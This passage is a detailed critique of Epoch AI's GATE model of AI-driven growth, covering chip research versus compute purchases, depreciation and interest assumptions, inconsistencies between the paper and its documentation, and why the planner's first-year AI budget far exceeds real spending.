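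GATE errs in the other direction on timing. In GATE, a better chip design immediately improves all chips purchased, whereas Davidson's model had an optional delay for fabs to catch up. GATE's planner can also get chips this year by paying enough, even when no amount of money could finish a real fab in time.

Greenblatt couldn't tell from the paper whether AI can speed up fab construction. In the equations it can't, because the exponent and the timescale stay the same however capable AI becomes. A world made richer by AI can still afford larger premiums.

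Epoch AI's researchers write in *GATE* that they plan to model chip manufacturing capacity directly, along with energy and other infrastructure. They expect that this could substantially change how soon and how widely AI is projected to be used. The planner would also have to decide how much to spend on factories before anyone needs their chips, a decision that GATE leaves out.

### Where the starting values come from

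The planner chooses future budgets, but GATE needs data on the present to determine what a dollar achieves. Epoch AI uses these defaults for hardware:

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research | $100 billion a year | Research budgets of large chip companies in 2022 |
| Compute purchases | $200 billion a year | Major AI companies' spending of about $50 billion a quarter in 2024 |
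| Growth of price-performance | 27.5% a year | A doubling about every 2.5 years |
| Loss of compute | 30% a year | Failures in the Titan supercomputer, 2012–2019 |

Epoch AI extrapolates the research figure from Intel's budget of $17.5 billion, the largest of the five it lists. It assumes that about 100 companies do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of it, and so on. These budgets add up to $91 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $100 billion. The other four listed budgets, from TSMC ($5.5 billion), Nvidia ($5.3 billion), AMD ($5 billion) and ASML ($3.4 billion), serve only as a check. The law predicts about $22 billion for these four combined, fairly close to the $19 billion they actually spent. Assuming 200 companies instead of 100 would raise the total by only 13 percent. The choice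 of Intel may matter more, since it mostly makes general-purpose processors.

An error in the starting budget would have surprisingly little effect. GATE uses that budget to set the constant θ<sub>H</sub>, so that $100 billion produces 27.5 percent progress. If the relevant budget were really $10 billion, any given amount of research would produce only 38 percent faster progress, because budget size has a weak effect in GATE.

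The starting figures for chip purchases and for the existing stock are hard to reconcile. At 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar, $200 billion would buy 2 × 10²⁹ operations a year. Epoch AI sets the compute initially available for running AI at 10²⁸, a twentieth of that, and lists no separate figure for the total stock. If the stock is close to 10²⁸, then under the adjustment-cost formula $200 billion buys only about $13 billion worth of chips. With a stock of 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, the highest estimate of the world's AI hardware that Epoch AI cites, the same money buys $88 billion worth. The starting stock therefore strongly affects how expensive early expansion is for the planner. Epoch AI reached 10²⁸ by dividing published estimates by ten, reasoning that not all of the hardware could go to AI training.

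The 30 percent loss rate is based on graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, which lasted about 2.8 years on average before they failed, though replacements installed in 2017 often lasted longer. The paper's other justification for the high rate is that newer chips make old ones obsolete. This is weaker, because *Q* counts operations, and an old chip performs as many operations a year as it did when new. If chips in modern data centers last longer than Titan's, the stock turns over more slowly, and better designs take longer to have an effect.

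GATE's optimizer, not any of these values, determines the first year's budget. Epoch AI warns that the model's early investments can therefore differ greatly from actual ones.

### How returns of 5.2 became 1.8

The exponents in the research equation matter more than the starting budget. One of them, λ<sub>H</sub>, determines how strongly progress responds to this year's spending. Epoch AI based it on the best data available, from research on the chess program Stockfish, which suggested a value of about 0.4 for human labor. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35, because part of any extra money goes into higher salaries and prices instead of more research, and got 0.14. Doubling the budget therefore speeds up chip progress by only 10 percent, compared with 100 percent in Davidson's main settings and 59 percent with Davidson's allowance for duplicated work.

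For φ<sub>H</sub>, *GATE* starts from Davidson's estimate that price-performance doubles 5.2 times when research doubles. The paper divides 0.4 by 5.2 to get 0.0769. But the exponent on dollars in the equation is 0.14, not 0.4, so the long-run return to a doubling of spending is

$$\frac{\lambda_H}{\phi_H} = \frac{0.14}{0.0769} \approx 1.8$$

The documentation contradicts this. It defines the returns as λ<sub>H</sub>/φ<sub>H</sub> and lists them as 5.2, with λ<sub>H</sub> at 0.14, which would make φ<sub>H</sub> about 0.027. The paper's own values are consistent, since its θ<sub>H</sub> of 0.192 gives 27.5 percent progress only when φ<sub>H</sub> is 0.0769. Neither description shows which version the online playground uses.

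The figure of 1.8 can be defended if doubling the money buys only 27 percent more research (2 to the power 0.35), because returns of 5.2 per doubling of research effort then become 1.8 per doubling of dollars. But GATE makes this price effect permanent, which is harder to defend. A sudden increase in funding bids up the pay of existing engineers, but over 20 years high pay also attracts new ones.

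Returns of 1.8 also fit the historical data poorly. In steady growth, the rate of progress equals the returns times the growth rate of the research budget. To sustain progress of 27.5 percent a year, research spending would have to grow by 15 percent a year with returns of 1.8, but by only 5.3 percent with returns of 5.2. Davidson's data for 2006 to 2022 show research growing at 5.4 percent a year while chips improved at 28 percent. Even if that series leaves out rising salaries, salaries would have had to grow almost 10 percent a year to bring research growth up to 15 percent.

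Davidson's 5.2 also refers to cumulative research, not annual spending. When spending has grown steadily for a long time, the two grow at the same rate, so the long-run ratio carries over from one model to the other. But what happens soon after a jump in spending depends mainly on λ, not on this ratio.

Suppose annual spending on hardware research doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion and then grows 5 percent a year. Under GATE's equation, chips after eight years are 18 percent better than if spending had started at $100 billion and grown at the same rate, assuming φ<sub>H</sub> is 0.0769. If φ<sub>H</sub> is 0.027, they are 20 percent better. The extra research costs about $1 trillion over the eight years. Under Davidson's equation, the same extra spending makes chips 4.4 times better.

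The difference between 1.8 and 5.2 therefore matters less over a decade than it appears to, because φ<sub>H</sub> takes effect only as improvements accumulate. Most of the gap between the two models comes from λ<sub>H</sub>, and the evidence for its value comes from chess software and an allowance for rising prices. Epoch AI's range for λ<sub>H</sub> is 0.0625 to 1. At the top of that range, GATE's planner would face returns to a crash program much like those in Davidson's model.

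The paper's text and tables disagree elsewhere too:

- The table gives the software exponent λ<sub>S</sub> a default of 0.0625, but the text uses 0.14. The table seems to have swapped the default with the bottom of the range.
- The text puts the starting budget for software research at $10 billion in a heading and calculates $5 billion just below it.
- An H100 costs $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another. This is harmless, since both prices round to the same starting value of *H*.

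Anyone who wants to reproduce a GATE result should state every parameter and not rely on "the defaults."

### Searching for the best plan

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so GATE searches for a solution numerically in one-year time steps. The search can vary five values for each year. Four divide output among its five uses, and one splits compute between training and running AI. *GATE* then uses exact formulas to assign workers and running AI systems to tasks.

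GATE reports results for 80 years but optimizes over 160, so the planner has 800 numbers to choose. If the plan stopped at year 80, the planner would gain nothing from chips or research that paid off later and would invest less and less toward the end. Extending the horizon moves this distortion outside the reported period. Epoch AI's researchers found that going beyond 160 years made a negligible difference.

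The program searches using gradient descent, which engineers also use to train AI systems. It starts with a guess at all 800 numbers, calculates total welfare and works out how a small change in each number would affect it. It then moves every number slightly in the direction that raises welfare, and repeats these steps until the improvements become very small or it reaches a set number of rounds.

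This method can stop at a plan that beats all similar plans but is worse than a very different one. It can also stall where welfare hardly changes from one plan to the next. The welfare formula makes this likely because, with η at 1.45, a thousandfold rise in consumption already provides 96 percent of the welfare gain that unlimited growth could bring. Once AI has made people that rich, good and mediocre plans differ very little in welfare.

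GATE has two checks for such failures. The first solves a simpler version in which the planner makes one set of choices for each phase of automation instead of each year. If the simple plan gives higher welfare, the main search has failed. The second replaces the welfare formula at very high consumption with one that flattens more slowly, then tests whether the resulting plan also does better under the original formula. Passing both checks doesn't prove that a plan is the best one. The paper's description of the solver still contains a drafting note about explaining how the program avoids getting stuck, but no explanation follows.

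Epoch AI warns that some results may be optimization errors and advises users to change the parameters slightly when a result looks strange. If a small change in an assumption produces a very different forecast, the optimizer is probably at fault. Greenblatt ran a simulation that never finished. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the solver as "some clunky variant of gradient descent" for a model with more than forty parameters, and says that the optional features, which include the research wedge and investor uncertainty, can make simulations especially unstable. The article also describes an attempt to rebuild GATE from the paper using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which produced much lower economic growth than the official version. It attributes the difference to errors in the rebuild, which is plausible, but the conflicting parameter values may also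 have contributed.

Optimization errors particularly affect the split between chips and research. Near the best plan, moving some money from one to the other barely changes total welfare, because the last dollar is worth about the same in either use. The program can therefore stop at a plan with nearly optimal welfare but a noticeably wrong research budget.

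## 2025: cheaper chips later or more chips now

GATE's planner divides money between chips and research so that the last dollar spent on each is worth the same. With some simplifications, both values can be calculated by hand from the published equations. The results illustrate the model's incentives but do not come from Epoch AI's solver.

### What a chip has to earn

Anyone who buys a chip today could buy it next year instead. Buying today means giving up a year's interest on the money, losing some chips to failure, and owning hardware that will soon cost less. A year's use has to be worth at least that much. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, give the standard formula:

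$$\text{cost of a year's use} = \text{price}\times(\text{interest}+\text{depreciation}-\text{price change})$$

In GATE, the normal price of a given amount of compute is 1/*H*, so it falls as fast as *H* grows, initially 27.5 percent a year. Depreciation is 30 percent a year. GATE has no interest rate, but the planner's preferences imply one: 5 percent for impatience plus 1.45 times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows 2.8 percent a year, the interest rate is 9 percent. A dollar's worth of chips must therefore earn 9 + 30 + 27.5 = 66.5 cents a year. For a $30,000 H100 running nonstop, that is $2.28 an hour, not counting electricity.

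This is the rate at the moment of purchase. Afterward, some chips fail and the rest earn less as computing gets cheaper, so a dollar's worth of chips brings in about 51 cents in the first year. After allowing for interest, the buyer recovers 86 percent of the purchase price within three years.

If progress doubles to 55 percent a year, the required return rises to 94 cents. A buyer who expects this would pay 29 percent less for a chip that does the same work today. Expected progress therefore discourages buying, although past progress encourages it by lowering the price. Nobody in GATE trades used chips, but the planner still faces the same cost because it could have bought the same computing power for less by waiting. Software progress doesn't change the required return because it improves old and new chips equally.

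### Waiting for a better computer

Scientists worked out the case for waiting for cheaper chips long before AI developers needed it. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, considered a researcher with a fixed budget and one long calculation to run, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take less than 26 months on current computers, the researcher should start immediately. If it would take longer, it is faster to wait until a new computer could finish it in 26 months. For example, a 41-month calculation finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before starting.

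The 26-month figure is 1/*g*, where *g* is the continuous growth rate of computing power per dollar. *Simulations* (2012) makes the same argument about scientific simulations, but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) models when an AI developer with a fixed budget and a deadline should buy chips. The developer gets the most computing done by buying 1/*g* years before the deadline, where *g* is the yearly rate of hardware progress. At the rate used in the paper, that is 3.6 years. If the developer also has to choose an algorithm at the start of the run, improving algorithms shorten this to 1.2 years. Using newer data, Epoch AI later put the longest worthwhile run at about nine months. It found that the training time of leading language models was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, which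 would bring them to that limit around 2027.

The nine-month limit applies to training runs, not chips, because a developer who abandons a run to use a better algorithm can keep the chips for the next one. The hardware-only figure, 1/*g*, is more relevant to the decision to buy. At 27.5 percent annual progress, it is 3.6 years. GATE's other assumptions, a 30 percent annual loss of chips and 9 percent interest on unspent money, shorten this, so the best time to buy is two years before the deadline. If the rate of progress doubles, the best time is 1.3 years before the deadline.

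GATE's planner wouldn't buy everything at once two years ahead, because rapid expansion is so expensive in the model. The planner also has no single deadline, since compute keeps raising output for as long as it runs. GATE includes the need to pay for chip progress, which the literature on waiting leaves out. One scientist can wait for better computers without funding their development, but if every customer waited, chip companies would have little revenue to spend on research, and the better computers might not arrive.

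### Does the 30 percent already include obsolescence?

Adding 27.5 percent to 30 percent would count the fall in chip prices twice if the 30 percent already included it. Dunn, Doms and colleagues (2004) warn against this error in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* In their example, a new PC always costs $1,000 but gets 25 percent better each year, and a PC loses 45 percent of its value in a year. About 25 points of that loss come from competition with better new machines, and the other 20 come from aging. Treating the whole 45 percent as depreciation and then adding the 25 percent price decline would count the decline twice.

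The 30 percent rate in *GATE* comes entirely from chip failures in the Titan supercomputer, although the paper also cites obsolescence. The 66.5 cents therefore doesn't count the decline in chip prices twice. If Epoch AI had based the rate on chip resale prices, which already reflect that decline, it would have had to subtract the decline first.

GATE's 30 percent is probably much too high as a failure rate. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that Titan's operators had to rework its graphics processors three times, twice for the mechanical assembly and once for the circuit boards. The chips' reliability also depended heavily on cooling. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts annual replacement rates in a newer academic cluster at 0.36 percent for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100. Those rates rest on only six replaced chips,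 and the H100s had been running for less than five months. Still, the true rate would have to be dozens of times higher than these to match GATE's.

The table shows how much this matters.

| Case | Interest | Chips lost | Price decline | Required return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 9% | 30% | 27.5% | 66.5 cents |
| Defaults, progress doubles | 9% | 30% | 55% | 94 cents |
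| 1% of chips lost | 9% | 1% | 27.5% | 37.5 cents |
| 1% of chips lost, progress doubles | 9% | 1% | 55% | 65 cents |

If chips are durable, falling chip prices account for almost three-quarters of the cost of owning them. Doubling the pace of progress then raises the required return by 73 percent, compared with 41 percent under GATE's defaults. GATE therefore overstates the cost of owning chips and understates how much expected progress discourages buying them.

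Some obsolescence fits neither category. Geske and colleagues found that personal computers lost most of their value because replacements got cheaper, while physical aging had a negligible effect. The second-largest cause was that new software and networks made old machines less useful. An AI chip could similarly lose value if new models needed more memory than it has. An old chip also takes up electricity and floor space that a newer chip could use better. GATE leaves these losses out, so its chips retire only when they fail.

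In 2026 old chips held their value better than this suggests. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s running into 2029. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for freely downloadable AI models keeps older chips useful, though Ornn runs a market for computing power and has an interest in the question. A Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), says an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22 percent in a month, and attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips.

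One month of rents is weak evidence. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. But a shortage does change the calculation, because the price decline in the formula is the expected fall in what buyers actually pay, including any premium for scarce chips. If that premium rises fast enough, an owner gains by holding chips even while designs improve.

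### What better chips are worth

A 1 percent improvement in *H* lets the planner buy the same compute for 1 percent less in every later year. This holds even with GATE's adjustment costs, because they also fall by 1 percent if the path of compute stays the same.

Suppose compute purchases stay at $200 billion a year, GATE's starting value. A 1 percent improvement saves $2 billion a year. At 9 percent interest, these savings would be worth $22 billion if they were permanent. But they shrink by about 4.5 percent a year, because each improvement makes the next one harder and brings chips closer to the physical limit, so they are worth only $14.8 billion.

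At GATE's starting budget of $100 billion, another $1 billion of research is a 1 percent increase. Since λ is 0.14, this speeds up progress by 0.14 percent, from 27.5 percent a year to about 27.54. After a year, chips are 0.0385 percent better than they would have been, which is worth $570 million. The planner would lose money on the extra $1 billion and should spend less on research.

To find the best budget in general, write *R* for research spending, *I* for all spending on compute and *n* for the growth rate of *I*. *D* is the remaining distance to the physical limit, measured as the natural logarithm of the possible improvement. The planner should add research until one more dollar produces a dollar of savings:

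$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda g}{R}}_{\text{extra progress per dollar}}\times\underbrace{\frac{I}{r-n+\phi g+g/D}}_{\text{value of extra progress}}=1$$

Rearranging gives the ratio of research to purchases:

$$\frac{R}{I}=\frac{\lambda g}{r-n+\phi g+g/D}$$

The numerator measures how strongly progress responds to research. In the denominator, interest *r* makes later savings worth less, while growth in purchases makes them larger. The last two terms are the 4.5 percent fading. With λ = 0.14, *g* = 0.275, φ = 0.0769, *D* = 11.5 and *r* = 0.09, the formula gives:

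| Growth of compute purchases | Research relative to purchases | Research budget if purchases are $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 | $57 billion |
| 3% | 0.37 | $73 billion |
| 6% | 0.51 | $103 billion |
| 9% | 0.85 | $171 billion |
| 12% | 2.6 | $511 billion |

At this interest rate, purchases that grow at 3 percent a year roughly keep pace with total consumption, so that row describes an economy in which chips keep a constant share. GATE's starting budgets have a ratio of 0.5, which makes sense only if purchases grow by about 6 percent a year indefinitely. Epoch AI estimated the two budgets separately, so they needn't satisfy the planner's condition. The mistake also has little effect, because cutting research from $100 billion to $57 billion would slow progress only from 27.5 to 25.4 percent a year.

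The formula assumes that chips keep improving at 27.5 percent a year, which isn't quite consistent with GATE, where research would have to grow 32 percent a year to sustain that rate. If progress slows as GATE's equation implies, the first two ratios rise slightly, to roughly 0.30 and 0.40, because improvements made today fade more slowly. Once chips are a thousand times better, the ratio with flat purchases is only about 0.08 if the research budget hasn't changed, because research then achieves much less.

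Changing λ has a far bigger effect. Across Epoch AI's range of 0.0625 to 1, with purchases flat, the ratio goes from 0.13 to 2.0. Davidson's research equation is even more favorable to research. With $80 billion a year of research, 20 years' worth accumulated, and $200 billion a year of chip purchases, the last research dollar would save about $4.60. In GATE, it saves 57 cents at a budget of $100 billion. The formula reliably shows which factors matter, but the evidence about λ is too weak to determine a budget.

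### Why research should come before a boom

The ratio rises steeply in the last rows of the table. The formula's denominator reaches zero when purchases grow 13.5 percent a year, and above that rate the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Purchases are then growing faster than interest and fading combined, so each year's savings are worth more than the previous year's, and the total is infinite.

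This can't happen in an economy where chips keep a constant share of spending. With GATE's preferences, each extra percentage point of growth in consumption per person raises the interest rate by 1.45 points, so the interest rate stays above the growth rate of chip purchases that rise in line with consumption. Purchases can grow faster than the interest rate only while their share of the economy is rising, which can't continue forever. During an AI boom, the planner therefore needs to add up savings year by year, including the years after purchases level off.

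Suppose purchases grow at a continuous 30 percent a year for ten years, from $200 billion to $4 trillion, and then stay flat. With the other values unchanged, research should start at about 2.5 times purchases, or nearly $500 billion. Five years later, it should be about 0.95 times purchases, or $850 billion. When the boom ends, the ratio of research to purchases is back to 0.29, and research is about $1.1 trillion. Research slightly more than doubles over the decade, while purchases grow 20-fold.

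Research comes first because a better design lowers costs throughout the boom if it is made at the start, but only for a small part of the boom if it is made in year nine. A low λ strengthens the case for starting early, since the planner can't make up for a late start by spending far more each year.

Higher interest rates weaken the result. If the boom makes consumption per person grow 10 percent a year, the interest rate rises to 19.5 percent, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to give up consumption now. Research should then start at only about 0.8 times purchases, which is still well above the 0.29 that applies when purchases are flat.

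The planner's decisions about buying chips and funding research also affect each other. More research makes chip prices fall faster, which gives the planner a reason to delay purchases. Delaying purchases makes research more valuable, because the planner then buys chips that the research has improved. The planner could therefore do well with heavy research followed by heavy chip buying, or with little research and early buying. A numerical search that starts near one of these plans may have trouble finding the other.

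### Who gains from the research

If the world spends $200 billion a year on chips, a 1 percent improvement in chips saves the planner $2 billion a year but saves a cloud company that makes 5 percent of the purchases only $100 million. At a research budget where the planner just breaks even on the last dollar, the company would get back five cents if it spent that dollar itself, so it does better to buy chips and let others pay for the research. This is less true if the company designs its own chips and can keep the improvements to itself.

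A chip maker gains more, but usually less than the planner. Suppose it supplies 80 percent of the market and can charge for a 1 percent improvement for two years before rivals catch up. The improvement is then worth about $2.8 billion to the maker and $14.8 billion to the planner. The maker might also win customers from its rivals, which benefits the company but saves the world no money beyond what the better chips save. Fierce competition can therefore raise research spending even when companies capture little of the benefit. The maker also has to consider that customers who expect rapid progress will pay less for today's chips.

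*GATE*'s research wedge is meant to represent the benefits that companies ignore. Its default is 8, but its effect depends on where the 8 enters the equations. According to the paper, the planner perceives research investment as one-eighth of its true size. Because λ is 0.14, dividing the investment by 8 makes the last dollar of research look only 25 percent less productive. Dividing the benefit itself by 8 would make it look 87.5 percent less productive, which is closer to the chip maker's situation in the example.

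The formula printed in the paper has neither effect. It leaves out one division by the wedge, and taken literally it would make the last research dollar look about six times *more* productive. This is presumably a mistake, since the surrounding text says the wedge lowers research spending. But it means a user who sets the wedge to 8 can't assume the planner will behave like a company that captures an eighth of the benefits.

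### When automation comes soon

If AI can soon do many more tasks, extra chips become valuable before research has had time to improve chip designs. Suppose the planner can spend an extra $100 billion a year for two years, and its existing purchases only replace chips that fail. Using the money to double the research budget would make new chips about 5.5 percent better by the end of the two years. The world's stock of compute would be less than 1 percent larger, because most of the chips in use would be older designs. Spending the money on chips instead would make the stock about 13 percent larger, even with GATE's steep adjustment costs.

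Buying chips now looks worse if automation is ten years away. Under GATE's depreciation rate, only 5 percent of the chips bought today would still work by then, while a design improvement made today would keep about 64 percent of its advantage. Any training done on the chips would still count, because GATE adds each year's training to all earlier training, but the same money would buy far more training later. At the failure rates that Zeoli reports, most of the chips would still be running after ten years, so GATE exaggerates how much depreciation favors waiting.

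Higher interest rates are also a reason to buy chips rather than fund chip research when automation is near. If consumption per person is about to grow 20 percent a year, the planner's interest rate rises from 9 to 34 percent. That reduces the value of a permanent improvement in chips by 65 percent, but the value of a chip with given earnings by only 27 percent, because the chip's earnings arrive sooner.

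Adjustment costs are another reason to buy early. If the planner would otherwise add 50 percent to the stock of chips this year and 100 percent next year, the cost of the last unit would rise from 8 times the normal price this year to 27 times next year. That increase is far more than better designs would save, so a chip bought this year would be worth having even if it sat idle until next year. A planner that foresees the increase therefore shifts purchases to this year until doing so no longer saves money. The larger stock also makes later expansion cheaper.

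Chip research is still worthwhile if automation comes early. If early automation leads to decades of enormous chip purchases, even small improvements in chips will save a great deal of money. The planner then has reason to cut consumption and spend more on both research and chips, with chips providing most of the benefit in the first few years.

### The same forces under a spending rule

In Davidson's model, none of these forces changes how fast the budgets grow after wake-up. Buyers don't delay purchases when chips start improving twice as fast, higher interest rates don't reduce research, and an expected boom in chip purchases doesn't bring research forward.

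Davidson's research budget falls relative to chip purchases after wake-up, as the planner's does in the example of a ten-year boom, but the two budgets differ in the early years. At 9 percent interest, the planner starts by spending nearly $500 billion a year on research. Davidson's budget starts at $80 billion and, growing at 17 percent a year, takes almost 11 years to reach that level.

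## 2025: what GATE's planner spends, and how reviewers responded

With its default settings, GATE's planner immediately devotes 20 percent of gross world product (GWP), nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE* reports that investment in the supply of compute may exceed 10 percent of GWP, about 50 times the level at the time. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), Epoch AI's follow-up on the model's results, puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24 percent of GWP. That is about 80 times the $305 billion total for chip purchases and research in GATE's own starting data.

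Epoch AI called the 20 percent figure unrealistic when it released the model, and says in the documentation that GATE's predictions are not its own forecasts. The result still needs explaining, because the first year's budget is one of the few parts of an 80-year simulation that anyone can check right away.

### A jump in the first year

By *GATE*'s figures, the world saves about 27 percent of its output, so the planner's AI budget nearly equals all current saving. Much of the money comes out of ordinary investment. Under *GATE*'s default settings, the world has $450 trillion of buildings, machines and other ordinary capital, which loses 6.5 percent of its value a year, so maintaining it costs about $29 trillion annually. If the planner stopped all maintenance, output would fall by only about 2.3 percent in the first year. The planner can therefore let ordinary capital run down for a while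 to pay for AI.

The planner can do this at once because nothing in GATE ties one year's budgets to the previous year's. Buying many chips quickly is expensive, but the planner still decides freely how much to spend on them, and research has no adjustment costs. In Davidson's model, compute spending grows at 22 percent a year after wake-up. At that rate, it would take almost 20 years to rise from $200 billion to $15 trillion.

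Epoch AI hasn't published amounts for the three parts of the AI budget. *GATE* charts compute investment and research over time but gives no figures for them in its text. Readers can't calculate the split from the 10 and 20 percent in the announcement either, because the 10 percent isn't tied to a particular year.

The planner's condition for the best research budget gives a rough idea of the split. If compute spending keeps a constant share of an economy that grows 20 percent a year, the planner should spend about 30 cents on hardware research for each dollar of compute. If compute gets $15 trillion of the $25 trillion, hardware research gets about $4.5 trillion, which leaves $5.5 trillion for software research. The hardware research budget would be 45 times its starting level but would speed up chip progress by only 70 percent, because λ is 0.14.

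The announcement says that AI spending comes before AI produces much value, but it doesn't say whether research or purchases rise first. The planner has a reason to fund research before a gradual boom in purchases, but that reason mostly disappears when it jumps straight to a high level of purchases.

### How many chips $15 trillion buys

Most of the planner's compute spending goes to the extra cost of expanding quickly. The table applies GATE's adjustment-cost formula to two estimates of the existing stock of compute: Epoch AI's figure of 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI, and the highest estimate it cites for the world's AI hardware.

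| | Stock of 10²⁸ | Stock of 3 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought for $200 billion, at normal prices | $13 billion | $88 billion |
| Chips bought for $15 trillion, at normal prices | $47 billion | $520 billion |
| Cost of the last chip, relative to normal price | 1,150 times | 90 times |

Raising compute spending 75-fold gets the planner only four to six times as many chips. The gap between the planner's budget and real spending is therefore much larger in dollars than in hardware.

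The last row also shows how much the planner values chips. It keeps buying until the last chip's value, counting all future effects, equals its cost. Economists call that value the chip's shadow value. For an H100 that normally costs $30,000, it would be between $2.7 million and $34 million. Part of this comes from the cost formula, in which a larger stock makes later expansion cheaper.

GATE treats the whole premium as lost output. In a real shortage, much of the premium would go to chip makers as profit, which they could spend on something else. A planner who counted only the real costs of expansion would calculate a lower total cost for the same number of chips.

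### Why the planner is in such a hurry

Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that AI would capture much of that value if it could do every task. If full automation adds $50 trillion a year to output and is ten years away, bringing it forward by one year gains an extra $50 trillion of output, worth about $20 trillion today at 9 percent interest. A budget of $25 trillion therefore isn't absurd if it brings full automation forward by more than a year.

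But if consumption per person grew 20 percent a year throughout the decade, the planner's interest rate would be 34 percent and the same gain would be worth only $1.7 trillion. Spending so much is therefore justified only if the benefits arrive sooner or grow larger than current wages. Both happen in GATE's default run, where growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and the planner can keep adding digital workers long after they outnumber people.

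The planner also knows the whole path of automation in advance, while a real investor might hesitate to build for demand that could be years away or never appear.

Finally, the planner counts benefits that investors can't charge for. Whether AI investment is a bubble depends on what investors get back, and they can lose money on a project that benefits the world enormously. Investment could therefore be both too low and a bubble, although Potlogea and Ho suggest that if GATE is even close to right, it is too low and not a bubble.

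### Epoch AI's explanations for the gap

Potlogea and Ho give a fairly long list of reasons why the world might invest so much less than the planner:

- AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits they create.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate.
- They may expect governments to restrict AI or to tax unusually high profits from it.
- Some tasks may be expensive to automate, especially physical ones that need robots.
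- People may avoid unfamiliar risks, assume that life will go on as usual, or copy what other investors do.
- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

They conclude that it is "not entirely clear" which of these matters most. They still think the result is some evidence that the world underinvests in AI, though they would weigh that against the harm AI development could do.

That seems to trust the model too much. An 80-fold gap between simulated and observed budgets is evidence that the simulation is wrong, as well as evidence that investors are. The items on the list also have different implications. If companies capture too little of the benefit, a subsidy could help. But if robots are expensive, the planner's optimal spending would be lower, and there may be no underinvestment to fix.

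Potlogea and Ho are reluctant to add more obstacles because they worry about forcing the model to produce a desired outcome. This worry is reasonable for growth in 2040, which nobody has observed, but less persuasive for current spending. Economists routinely adjust models to match the present before using them to predict the future, and *GATE* suggests that users try calibrating it to current compute spending.

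### Adding doubt about automation

One of GATE's optional settings makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user lists several possible ceilings, such as 50, 80 and 100 percent of tasks, and gives each a probability. The paths look the same to the planner until they reach their ceilings, so it chooses the plan with the highest average welfare across all of them. When automation passes one of the ceilings, the planner rules out that path, updates its probabilities and makes a new plan in the same way for the paths that remain.

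*GATE* and its documentation give different rules for updating the planner's beliefs about where automation stops. Suppose the planner starts with a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it never stops. Once AI automates more than half of tasks, the paper's rule keeps the ratio between the two remaining possibilities, so their chances become 60 and 40 percent. Epoch AI's documentation instead divides the rejected 50 percent equally between them, which gives 55 and 45 percent. The paper's rule is the standard one, and the documentation's makes the planner a little too optimistic about full automation.

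Potlogea and Ho tested a simpler case with equal chances that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks or reaches all of them. Combining this uncertainty with the research wedge cut initial AI investment from 24 percent of GWP to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion. The wedge alone barely changed investment, so uncertainty seems to account for most of the drop.

An even chance that 70 percent of tasks will never be automated lowers the planner's spending only from 24 to 15 percent of GWP, because the planner would still gain a lot from automating the other 30 percent. If all the money went to compute, the adjustment-cost formula implies that this fall in spending corresponds to a drop of about 30 percent in the shadow value of the last chip.

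The planner also has to spend for a long time before it learns whether full automation is possible, and if it invests too little, it never finds out. With the default settings, AI can do 30 percent of tasks only after the largest training run has grown about 5,000-fold in effective compute.

In the simulation, the most optimistic path that the user includes always turns out to be true. The setting can therefore show how doubt delays investment, but not what happens when a planner spends trillions of dollars on automation that never comes. It also leaves out doubts about timing, because all the paths need the same amount of compute to reach a given level of automation. Real investors may worry less about whether AI will do a job than about whether it will do so before their chips wear out.

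### What the research wedge does

The research wedge, written ξ, should make research look less productive to the planner, but the printed formula does the opposite. If the planner sees only 1/ξ of its research investment, the value it sees in another research dollar should be proportional to

$$\frac{d}{dI}\left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{\lambda}=\frac{1}{\xi}\,\lambda\left(\frac{I}{\xi}\right)^{\lambda-1}$$

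The paper's formula omits the first 1/ξ, and the remaining exponent is negative because λ is less than 1. The documentation online in December 2026 still has the same formula.

In a third version, from the paper's description of the solver, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of ξ. If this means dividing the benefit itself by ξ, the effect is much stronger. The table compares the perceived and true values of the last research dollar when λ is 0.14.

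| Wedge | Formula as printed | Investment divided by wedge | Benefit divided by wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 times | 0.91 times | 0.5 times |
| 10 | 7.2 times | 0.72 times | 0.1 times |
| 20 | 13 times | 0.66 times | 0.05 times |

Potlogea and Ho used a wedge of 10. If the total value of faster progress stays the same, a wedge of that size would multiply the research budget by ten under the printed formula, but cut it by 31 percent under the second version and 93 percent under the third. Their finding that initial investment barely changed fits the second version best if research is a substantial part of the AI budget. If research is only a small part, the third version would fit too. The paper and documentation don't show which version the simulator uses.

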